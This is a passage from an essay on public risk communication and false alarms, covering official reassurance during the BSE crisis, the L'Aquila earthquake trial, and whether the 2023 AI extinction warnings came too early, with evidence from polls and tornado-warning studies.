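Sales of beef products immediately fell by about 40 percent, and by the end of April households were eating about a quarter less beef than a year earlier. On 27 March the European Union banned worldwide exports of British beef and cattle. It began to relax the ban in 1999 and fully lifted it in 2006. To keep older cattle out of the food supply, the government paid farmers to have them destroyed. More than three million had been destroyed by 2000, and the crisis cost taxpayers over £3 billion in its first few years. The BSE Inquiry counted more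 than 170,000 other cattle that had died of BSE or had to be put down.

By the time Phillips reported, over 80 people had died of vCJD or were dying of it. The disease has now killed 178 people in the United Kingdom. Annual deaths peaked in 2000, and new cases have almost stopped.

Most of the financial damage would probably have happened whatever officials had said beforehand. News that beef had probably given ten young people a fatal brain disease was enough to stop many people buying it, and other European governments had their own consumers to protect. Years of reassurance may have made the shock worse, but nobody can tell from the sales figures by how much.

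### What happened to trust

The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing what they saw as an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that when the government announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably been transmitted to people, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about risks.

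That is the judgement of three well-informed people who had read a great deal of evidence, but it is not a measurement, and the period they had to review ended on the day of the announcement. The polls are less clear. The polling company MORI asked Britons whom they trusted to tell the truth. Trust in government ministers was 11 percent in 1993 and 12 percent in 1997, the year after the announcement. Trust in civil servants went from 37 to 36 percent. MORI did not ask about scientists in 1993, but 63 percent trusted them in 1997.

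MORI's polls therefore show no sign of a collapse in general trust. But trust in ministers was already very low by 1993, and the question was not about food or disease. Trust in ministers then almost doubled by 1999, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives, which suggests that party politics influenced the answers more than beef did. Someone could have given MORI the same answer in both years and still have stopped believing the agriculture ministry when it called a food safe. To detect that, a pollster would have had to ask the same people about official statements on food risks before and after March 1996.

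The government acted as though it had lost the public's confidence. In 2000 it opened the Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from a ministry that was also responsible for farming. The inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, although many people had assumed that its double role explained the reassurance.

The Independent reported that the Phillips inquiry had criticised almost everyone in authority, from ministers to civil servants, but the inquiry itself wrote that most of those responsible emerged with credit. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2000), an editorial in the medical journal *The Lancet*, was closer to the inquiry's view and blamed departments, committees and systems of communication more than individuals. Unlike the Italian earthquake experts who were later tried for what they told the town of L'Aquila, no official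 went on trial for reassuring people about beef.

### Spinal cords in the slaughterhouse

The reassurance also weakened enforcement of the offal ban. The ban could protect the public only if slaughterhouse workers cut out every spinal cord and inspectors checked that they had. This is tedious work, and people do it more carefully if they think a scrap of tissue could kill somebody. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government did not explain the possible danger even to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

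In this way the reassurance weakened the measure that was supposed to make it true. The damage would have occurred even if vCJD had never appeared in the news and nobody had felt betrayed.

Public statements were only part of the cause, however. The officials were not hiding a private fear. The inquiry wrote, in a passage quoted by The Independent, that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". People who feel that way may be slack about enforcement even if they say nothing in public. Brown also told MPs that the inquiry had blamed the political taste for deregulation for worsening enforcement.

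Controls on animal feed failed on a larger scale. More than 40,000 cattle born after the feed ban of July 1988 still developed BSE, largely because traces of cattle remains got into cattle feed at mills that also handled pig and poultry feed, which could legally contain them. Experiments later showed that less than a gram of infected brain could give a cow the disease, while officials had assumed that it took much more. Franker public statements would not have corrected this scientific mistake.

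The number of people killed by the lax controls is harder to establish. If the government's advisers were right that the first victims had eaten infected tissue before the offal ban, better enforcement in the 1990s would not have saved them. An earlier ban might have saved some. In February 1989 Southwood's group had advised only that manufacturers should keep such offal out of baby food, and the wider ban took effect nine months later. Anyone who thought the danger to adults was real would have found that delay hard to defend.

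### Was "remote" a reasonable judgement?

On the evidence of early 1989, the Southwood group's forecast that BSE was unlikely to infect people was probably reasonable. Scrapie had existed for two centuries without a known human victim, which was a fair reason to think that a similar disease would not infect people, and no human case contradicted it. The Independent's *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'* reports that Phillips later said BSE was a new and more potent disease, but Southwood's group had no way to know that. The later human cases do not refute the forecast, because it said only that infection was unlikely.

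This is a better defence of the estimate than of how officials used it. Even a small chance of infecting a nation of beef eaters with an incurable disease is serious, as Southwood's group had pointed out. The defence also weakens over time. Officials knew about the cat by the summer of 1990 and about the teenagers by the end of 1995, yet by then the description of the risk had changed from "remote" to "no conceivable risk".

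The inquiry recommended that advisory committees not water down their assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public. Officials may have paid little attention. Just Food reports that Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, the geneticist on the inquiry, feared its 16 volumes would become a "£26m doorstop". In 2001 he complained that the task force handling that year's foot-and-mouth outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's advice.

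In May 1990, Acheson could have said that BSE probably could not infect people, that the cat had made him less sure, and that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses removed the brain and spinal cord completely. If he had, sales would probably have fallen further that summer, and some farmers would have suffered for a danger that most experts still thought unlikely. The people infected in the 1980s would have died anyway. But shoppers who heard the announcement of March 1996 would already have known that BSE might infect people, and slaughterhouse inspectors would have known for six years why it mattered if a few inches of spinal cord were left in a carcass.

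## L'Aquila, 2009: reassurance before an earthquake

On 31 March 2009, a senior official told television viewers that months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila posed no danger. Six days later, a large earthquake there killed 309 people. A court later convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, though the scientists won their appeal.

### Tremors and a radon detector

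The tremors began in October 2008 and became more frequent in the new year, with more than 100 near the city in March alone. Seismologists call this a swarm, a burst of earthquakes in one area with none much larger than the rest. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019), which draws on more than 1,100 pages of trial papers, describes repeated school closures and cracks opening in buildings, many of which experts had known to be weak for at least 20 years. Residents asked for inspections and for the city's emergency plans, but people interviewed for the paper said there were no plans.

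Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, said he could tell when a large earthquake was coming. He had built detectors to measure radon, a radioactive gas whose level in air and water sometimes changes around the time of an earthquake. Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty*, explain that most scientists don't trust the method because rock releases radon so often that relying on it would cause constant false alarms. The gas also spreads through the air, which makes it hard to say where an earthquake would strike.

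From February the media reported Giuliani's forecasts widely, and some people left their towns because of them. At least two of the forecasts were false alarms. On 29 March he told the authorities to expect a strong earthquake within a week, probably centred on Sulmona. The earthquake came just over a week later near L'Aquila, about 40 kilometres from Sulmona, so anyone who had fled from Sulmona to L'Aquila would have moved closer to it.

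Government scientists replied that nobody had a valid way to predict earthquakes, that swarms were common in the region and that the chance of a larger shock remained small. This was technically correct, according to Thomas Jordan's *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), but it did not calm people. Jordan, an American seismologist, led the international commission that reviewed earthquake forecasting for the Italian government after the disaster. Albarello suggests that scientists had left forecasting to enthusiasts like Giuliani by denying that any reliable forecast was possible.

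### A meeting called to reassure

On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 earthquake, the strongest so far, shook the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Department of Civil Protection, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible, and called the announcement "bullshit". In the call, which a wiretap recorded, he also told her he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people".

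Bertolaso also told Stati the experts would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and so the really harmful earthquake would never come. He was ruling out the worst kind of earthquake, though he had just scolded her staff for ruling out more earthquakes.

The Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on hazards, met the next evening for an hour. Six scientists and engineers attended, along with local politicians and Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist. There is no recording, and the formal minutes are dated the day of the earthquake, which is a reason to treat them with some caution. But someone at the meeting told Imperiale and Vanclay that the minutes matched what had happened.

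According to the minutes, the scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes, that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger and that they had done little damage. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said nothing could be predicted from the swarm, but it was a reminder that L'Aquila was in an earthquake zone and would have a big earthquake sooner or later. He said the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Nobody asked the regional officials what plans they had for that week. Stati closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public.

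Television viewers heard a different message. Broadcasters used an interview De Bernardinis had given a local station a few hours before the meeting, rather than the later press conference. He said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. He added that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry.

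The scientists and De Bernardinis both gave people the impression that a large earthquake was unlikely in the next few days. But De Bernardinis also gave residents a reason to find another tremor comforting, although if Barberi was right, they could learn nothing new from it.

Scientific American's *The L'Aquila Verdict*, an opinion piece, criticizes the scientists for leaving town without speaking and letting an official describe their views. This is unfair to Barberi, who appeared at the press conference, and the piece wrongly places the interview after the meeting. But the criticism is partly fair, because De Bernardinis had made a false statement in the scientists' name, and any of them who saw the broadcast could have corrected it in the following days.

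Imperiale and Vanclay go further and suggest that the scientists were stooges in a political stunt. Their evidence is that Barberi and Mauro Dolce, an engineer, each phoned Bertolaso that night and told him that the meeting "went as instructed". The calls suggest that both men knew what Bertolaso wanted from the meeting, but don't show that either said anything he did not believe, or that the other four scientists knew of any instructions.

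### Do small earthquakes use up the energy?

The claim about energy contains a little truth. Cartlidge explains in *How to forecast an earthquake* that after a stretch of fault slips, another earthquake of similar size there tends to be less likely for a while. But the slip adds stress to neighbouring faults, making an earthquake on them more likely.

Small tremors also release far too little energy. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that struck L'Aquila released about 2,800 times as much as a magnitude 4 tremor. Bertolaso's hundred tremors would together have released less than 4 percent of the L'Aquila earthquake's energy.

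Seismologists also know from earthquake records that one earthquake tends to bring others. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the full report of Jordan's commission, describes statistical models in which every earthquake can trigger more. These are usually smaller, but there is typically about a 10 percent chance that one will be larger than the earthquake that triggered it. A new tremor therefore gave residents reason to worry slightly more, though De Bernardinis had told them to worry less.

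### The people who stayed indoors

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. People in this part of Italy traditionally spend the night outside after a tremor, and some residents went out to sleep in their cars. Vincenzo Vittorini debated with his wife and their terrified nine-year-old daughter whether to go out too. He remembered hearing from the authorities that each shock made a major earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay. At 3.32 a.m. a major earthquake brought down their apartment building and killed his wife, his daughter and five other people.

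Prosecutors argued that 29 of the 309 people who died, about 9 percent, would have gone outside if nobody had reassured them. The true figure could be higher, because when a whole household died, nobody was left to explain why they had stayed inside.

It could also be lower. The witnesses were recalling a decision after they knew how badly the official advice had turned out, and some of the bereaved were seeking damages. People also had other reasons to stay in bed, such as a child who needed sleep or embarrassment at having believed one of Giuliani's false alarms. Some of those who went out at eleven might have gone back inside by half past three.

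At the appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear link between the meeting and what residents did. In *The L'Aquila trial*, Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues (2015) make the related argument that the reassuring message did not come from the meeting or from the reports of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), and they emphasise the role of the media. They weren't neutral, since two of the defendants had held senior posts at INGV. But De Bernardinis recorded the most damaging statement before the scientists had met, which supports the paper's argument about that statement.

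Vittorini's testimony is stronger evidence than a general memory of feeling reassured, because he said he stayed because of the specific false claim De Bernardinis had made on television. He might have heard the claim elsewhere, since Bertolaso believed it too. A better test would compare what the same families did before and after the broadcast. If people who had gone outside after the shock of 30 March stayed indoors after the similar one on 5 April, the reassurance would be a likely cause.

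The reassurance probably kept some people indoors who then died, but any exact number would be a guess. Most of the 309 people killed would probably have been in bed whatever anyone had said on television.

### A chance of one in a thousand

According to Jordan and colleagues, a forecaster could have calculated from the earlier tremors that an earthquake of that size was 5 to 25 times as likely as usual on 6 April across an area of about 3,600 square kilometres. In the 100 square kilometres or so where the tremors had occurred, it was about 100 times as likely. The chance of one that day was still much below 1 percent.

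Cartlidge uses a similar calculation to give the odds of a powerful earthquake within 10 kilometres of the city in the next three days. Jordan and colleagues also tried a second method, based on how often moderate shocks have come before large ones. The last column shows what would happen if officials evacuated the city every time the odds reached that level.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance within three days | Needless evacuations for each useful one |
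|---|---|---|
| Long-term average (Cartlidge) | 1 in 200,000 | 199,999 |
| Triggering model, a few hours before the earthquake (Cartlidge) | about 1 in 1,000 | about 999 |
| Record of earlier shocks (Jordan and colleagues) | about 0.8 percent, or 1 in 125 | about 124 |

Scientists made all these calculations after the disaster, and the middle figure applies to the last few hours before the earthquake, not to the evening of the meeting. Jordan and colleagues warn that the two short-term methods are too uncertain for the difference between them to mean much. But both suggest that the danger had risen steeply and that a major earthquake was still unlikely on any given day.

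Of 26 large Italian earthquakes in about 60 years, six had a moderate shock nearby in the three days before. The chance that a moderate shock will be followed by a large earthquake is much lower than 6 in 26, because moderate shocks are far more common than large ones and the great majority lead to nothing worse.

The scientists at the meeting concluded that they had no reason to call a sequence of small earthquakes a sure precursor of a strong one. That was true, but it left out that a strong one had become more likely. Cartlidge writes that they did not think the swarm had significantly raised the chances. If so, they made a scientific mistake of their own, which De Bernardinis's remarks have overshadowed.

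Jordan thinks Giuliani's forecasts had drawn the authorities into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake would strike. They could not know the answer, but they wanted to calm people, and many residents took their statements as a promise that there would be no large earthquake.

### What they could have said instead

Experts in California had faced a similar decision a week earlier. On 24 March a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault, and they held a teleconference within hours. They put the chance of a larger earthquake in the following days at 1 to 5 percent, and told the civil authorities that the danger had increased and by how much. Their method was rough. Jordan, who sits on the state's earthquake council, told Cartlidge that the council often relied on "back of the envelope calculations". No large earthquake followed.

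Explaining a low probability to the public is harder. In AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014), David Wolman, a writer who investigated the first trial, says that scientists who hear "improbable" remember that rare events do occur, while other people take the word to mean that the event won't happen.

Psychologists usually advise giving risks as simple counts, such as one in a thousand, because people understand them better than percentages. Demichelis and Ongaro point out that this advice may fail for rare disasters, because people tend to treat a chance as zero once it is small enough. "Two hundred times as likely as usual" might move them more because it hides how small the chance is. An honest expert would have to give both figures, and people would still have to decide where to sleep.

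A resident's risk depended on the building. The earthquake killed 309 people and displaced about 65,000, or roughly one death for every 210 people displaced. At that ratio, if the chance of the earthquake was 1 in 1,000, an average resident's chance of dying in it over those three days was about 1 in 210,000. This helps explain why, as Gulia (2016) reports, the increase in danger during such sequences is too small to justify evacuation when officials weigh costs against benefits. But for a family in a cracked building where an earthquake would kill one occupant in ten, each member's risk would be 1 in 10,000, about twenty times the average, and a night in the car would be a minor inconvenience.

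On 31 March the commission could have said that a damaging earthquake in the next few days was very unlikely but much more likely than usual, and that small shocks did not make people safer. It could have advised anyone in a weak or cracked building to sleep elsewhere if possible, especially after a strong tremor, and told everyone else that their habit of going outside after a tremor was sensible. The city could have told people where to go and whom to ask for a building inspection.

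This would not have given Vittorini an argument for staying indoors, though it might not have saved many people. Nights in a car are tiring, and by 5 April some families would have gone back to their beds.

### The trial

In August 2009 a local lawyer filed a complaint on behalf of people seeking justice or compensation, and in June 2010 prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and the six scientists. In court documents, prosecutors accused the seven of giving the authorities and the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information" about the danger, not of failing to predict the earthquake. Scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes.

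On 22 October 2012, Judge Marco Billi found all seven guilty and sentenced each to six years in prison. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court upheld his conviction over only 13 of the 29 deaths. According to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, the judges said his was the only case in which anyone could prove a link between an expert's words and some victims' actions. Citizens waiting outside shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself.

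Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

Lucy Jones, an adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the appeal result seemed appropriate because De Bernardinis had made the public statements that played down the risk. That seems right as a matter of criminal guilt, since a court has to connect particular words with particular deaths. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, argue that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down dangers and faced few consequences when they were wrong. De Bernardinis's conviction made those consequences more serious. But scientists may also conclude from the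 outcome that they are safest when they advise in private and let an official speak publicly, even if the official gets their advice wrong.

### More guarded experts

Three months after the first verdict, a series of tremors shook the Garfagnana area of Tuscany. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* reports that a mayor evacuated a town centre on 31 January 2013, and alarm spread to the surrounding districts. Councils advised thousands of people to sleep in their cars or in schools, and staff evacuated hospitals and care homes. No large earthquake came, and everyone went home the next day.

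Franco Gabrielli, who by then ran the Department of Civil Protection, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman said that scientists who thought a risk was between zero and 40 percent would now say 40, even if they believed it was closer to zero.

Both spoke for a department whose former deputy head had just received a prison sentence, so they had reason to blame the court. After 309 deaths, councils might have been this cautious even without a trial. Stefano Gresta, the president of INGV, agreed that the convictions had made scientists more careful to keep to their results and interpretations. But he thought something had also gone wrong as the scientists' assessment passed between levels of government. The BBC traces that night's escalation to a single tweet from a council.

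The episode is therefore better evidence that scientists felt threatened than that the verdict caused the evacuations. The seismologist Ian Main, a member of Jordan's commission, feared that possible prosecution would discourage experts from giving honest opinions, while the spokeswoman complained that they now exaggerated.

### Forecasts before the next crisis

Jordan's commission published its main recommendations in October 2009. It wanted the authorities to give the public regular information about the short-term chance of an earthquake, even in quiet periods, so that people would not see such numbers for the first time during a crisis. It also wanted officials to decide in advance which probability should trigger which measure, much as Grace suggests institutions do when they create their own fire alarms. Finally, it recommended that an independent panel assess forecasts, including those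 of amateurs like Giuliani.

Jordan adds that scientists should supply the probabilities and officials should decide how to act on them, because confusing the two jobs had caused trouble at L'Aquila. This division protects the public only if people can read the scientists' own words, since otherwise an official could still announce that the scientific community sees no danger.

Practice changed more slowly than recommended. INGV began issuing daily aftershock forecasts as a scientific test on 7 April 2009, the day after the disaster, and they tracked the aftershocks well. But in 2011 Jordan and colleagues found that none of the six earthquake-prone countries they had studied, including Italy, Japan and the United States, ran a regularly updated national forecasting system. Scientists in New Zealand made more practical use of such forecasts after a large earthquake near Christchurch in 2010,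 using them to keep the public informed and to revise the region's building codes.

Warner Marzocchi, an INGV scientist who tested one of the Italian models, warned that acting on such low probabilities would very likely cause false alarms, which could lead people to ignore later warnings. That is a good reason to set a much lower threshold for cheap measures, such as opening a shelter for people who want to leave home, than for evacuating a city.

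Jordan still considers strong buildings more important than any short-term forecast, and Barberi said much the same at the 31 March meeting. But nobody could have rebuilt L'Aquila in the six days before the earthquake, and residents needed to know where to sleep that week.

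## The AI warnings of 2023 and the worry that they came too early

In the spring of 2023, prominent AI researchers and executives warned that AI might one day kill everyone. Seismologists can count false alarms because earthquakes are common, but human extinction could happen only once. That June, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), worried that the warnings had come too early. If AI became truly dangerous only decades later, people might remember 2023 as a false alarm and ignore new warnings from experts.

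### Three warnings in ten weeks

Chatbots had been in the news for months by then. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it gained users faster than any application before it. In mid-March 2023 the company released a more capable model, GPT-4.

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs and eventually replace humans. The letter was dated 22 March, but the news broke on 29 March, and Kahn (2023) reported it that day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who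 sign*. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) cite the halt in recombinant DNA research as a precedent. But Berg's committee had asked colleagues to put off a short list of experiments, many of which depended on funding from a single agency, and everyone complied. The pause letter addressed companies that were competing with one another, and "more powerful than GPT-4" had no settled definition, though the institute suggested measuring the computation used in training. None of the leading companies announced a pause.

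On 1 May the news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the neural network research behind chatbots. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He warned about convincing fakes, lost jobs and people who would use AI for harm. He also no longer believed, as he once had, that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

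Like Berg, Hinton warned about his own field. His warning also fits Grace's suggestion that a famous scientist's worry can work like a fire alarm.

The third warning, on 30 May, was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

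The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to make this easier and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. This was close to building the alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. Readers could see from the public list of names who was worried, but the statement proposed no remedy. Leaving one out probably attracted more signatories, since the three chief executives who signed had not signed the pause letter.

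### What the warnings changed

Many Americans were already worried about AI before the warnings of 2023. In a Monmouth University poll from that January (listed by AI Impacts), 55 percent were worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll published two weeks before the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited that poll and said the statement affirmed "growing public sentiment".

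Asking the same question before and after the warnings can help show whether they added anything. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) asked Americans about the possibility that AI will end the human race. YouGov repeated the question that November, and YouGov (2025) reports two later results.

| Date | What US adults said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Worried about AI as an existential threat | 55% | AI Impacts |
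| 3 April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| Mid-May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% | Daily Maverick |
| 20 November 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | YouGov |
| March 2025 | The same | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | The same | 43% | YouGov |

Only the YouGov figures are comparable with one another. They show no lasting rise after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, though a brief rise could have ended by November. The pause letter could have had an effect that the figures don't capture, because it had already been in the news for five days when YouGov first asked.

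Answers to other questions did change. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. All three warnings came in that period, but so did GPT-4 and millions of people's first months with a chatbot. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of asking. Asking people to name top threats comes closer to measuring salience than asking how worried they are. The British result could mean that the warnings brought AI to mind without making many people think it more dangerous, but ChatGPT could have done the same.

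When pollsters showed Americans the statement, 59 percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample for their reasons. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change, and 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so the phrase that conveyed how serious the danger was also gave people a reason to disagree.

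The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also listed signs of government attention in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. It noted that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had shared the statement and said his government was looking at the issue "very carefully". It also noted that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, while a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk. But the White House published that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, and Sunak had also met the heads of the AI companies before the statement came out. The pause letter could have influenced both the plan and the meeting, though officials usually spend months writing a plan like that.

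At the end of March, the Future of Life Institute said its letter had given voice to a "huge undercurrent of concern". Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) later said the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The first description fits the polls better. The institute also listed a tougher European stance among the developments since the letter, but the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021.

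The clearest sign of the extinction statement's influence is a speech Sunak gave that October, a few days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He quoted the statement in full and added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet. His government had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, so it might well have held some kind of summit anyway. Still, since he used the experts' own sentence to explain his policy, he probably took at least part of his description of the danger from them.

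### "Too successful too soon"

Ó hÉigeartaigh supported much of this outreach but feared it had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30, although he could not rule out something sooner. But colleagues he talked to outside the field often seemed to have got the impression that the danger was close.

He asked readers to imagine a 2028 in which AI progress had been slower. AI has brought benefits and some ordinary harms, but nothing near a catastrophe, and the fuss of 2023 looks silly. People compare it to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that many remember as a failed prophecy of collapse. Politicians who took up the cause are embarrassed. But the danger remains and may only now be approaching its most serious stage, and the experts have already used up the support they need.

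He therefore advised experts to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to explain why preparation had to start early anyway. He urged them not to celebrate winning a debate they might lose again within five years, and not to assume everyone now agreed, since most AI researchers probably did not. He also wanted them to work with critics who thought talk of extinction distracted from AI's present harms, partly because those critics might look right in 2028.

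One reader replied that even if the dangerous systems were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader expected impressive AI to discredit the warnings, because people would enjoy useful products that seemed harmless and conclude that the "doomers" had nearly deprived them of something wonderful. A third thought that people would stay worried because AI would keep causing visible harm and feeling strange.

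In late 2026 the imagined date is still two years away, but the scenario already looks unlikely. AI has improved much faster than in the scenario, and leaders of AI companies issued new warnings in September 2026. Public concern fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 37 percent in March 2025, but it recovered most of that loss within three months. A cry-wolf effect might explain the dip but not the recovery, because the catastrophe had still not happened when concern rose again.

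Ó hÉigeartaigh's forecast was about what would happen if progress was slow, so this does not refute it. Some politicians did turn against regulation, as he predicted, but they seldom said that the experts had been wrong before. In 2025 Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected remarks by two of them, who both used arguments they could have made if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said that it would protect large companies from new competitors.

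### What tornado warnings show

The cry-wolf premise is easier to test on weather. American forecasters issue tornado warnings often, and about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after allowing for other measured differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. This is the strongest evidence for the premise because it concerns real casualties. But the study did not observe who ignored which warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed.

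LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) reports an experiment that controlled the advice participants received. Night after night, participants decided whether to pay for salting a town's roads. The advice sometimes wrongly predicted ice. More false alarms made participants somewhat less willing to trust and follow it, but small changes in the number made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

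Surveys of people who live with tornadoes conflict on whether false alarms make people less responsive to warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no such link. Both papers found that people's impressions of how often warnings were false had little to do with the true rate. In the 2019 survey, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

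These results suggest that a cry-wolf effect exists but is often small and sometimes absent. Forecasters can reduce it by giving probabilities, which is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended for AI.

### A warning without a track record

Tornado warnings come with a deadline, so people can learn whom to trust. Suppose a resident starts out thinking her local forecaster is equally likely to be good, with half of his warnings coming true, or poor, with a quarter coming true. After ten false alarms in a row, she should be about 98 percent sure that he is poor.

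Now suppose she thinks the AI researchers are as likely to be right as wrong, and that if they are right, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year. After three years without one, her confidence in them should fall only from 50 to 49 percent. The extinction statement gave no date, so those three years are almost no evidence against it.

People may not reason this way. If they heard "soon" when the experts meant "perhaps within decades", they will judge the experts by what they heard. One person in the Rethink Priorities survey disagreed with the extinction statement because they had written a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". This respondent was counting false alarms from long before 2023, over which the experts who signed the statement had no control.

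The extinction statement also differs from a tornado warning because nobody would survive to see it proved right. Anyone alive to check such warnings will find only disasters that did not happen. People can fairly judge the experts only on smaller claims, such as when AI will be able to do a certain task. Hinton's claim that machines smarter than people might be much closer than he once thought can be judged this way, and progress since 2023 counts in his favour.

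False alarms also inconvenience people, and a family that spends an hour in the cellar for nothing has a reason to stay upstairs next time. Hardly anyone gave up anything because of the 2023 warnings, since the companies went on training models. The tornado studies would be a better guide if governments had imposed a long, expensive moratorium and then found no sign of danger. Some people who signed the pause letter have since come to worry that it could weaken later calls for a pause. One safety researcher wrote in 2025 that the letter looked "a bit premature", because calling for a pause too early may use up the political will for a later one. The researcher thought a conditional pause, agreed in advance and triggered by evidence, would be easier to get adopted. The extinction statement carries less of this risk because it asked for no particular sacrifice.

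### Waiting for the right moment

Experts who take the cry-wolf argument seriously still have to decide when to speak. In the spring of 2023 Oliver Guest, writing for Rethink Priorities, introduced the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which a relevant audience is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident, a book or the opinion of colleagues could cause this concern, and it could arise suddenly or gradually. The term therefore covers both Yudkowsky's alarm and Grace's slow build-up of concern.

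Guest pointed out that different audiences may reach this point at different times or never. A safety agreement between companies might require only their leaders to reach it, while a national law might also require officials and the public to do so. AI might also advance too fast for the public to change its mind in time. He thought experts could make this point come sooner by raising the alarm, but was not sure they should.

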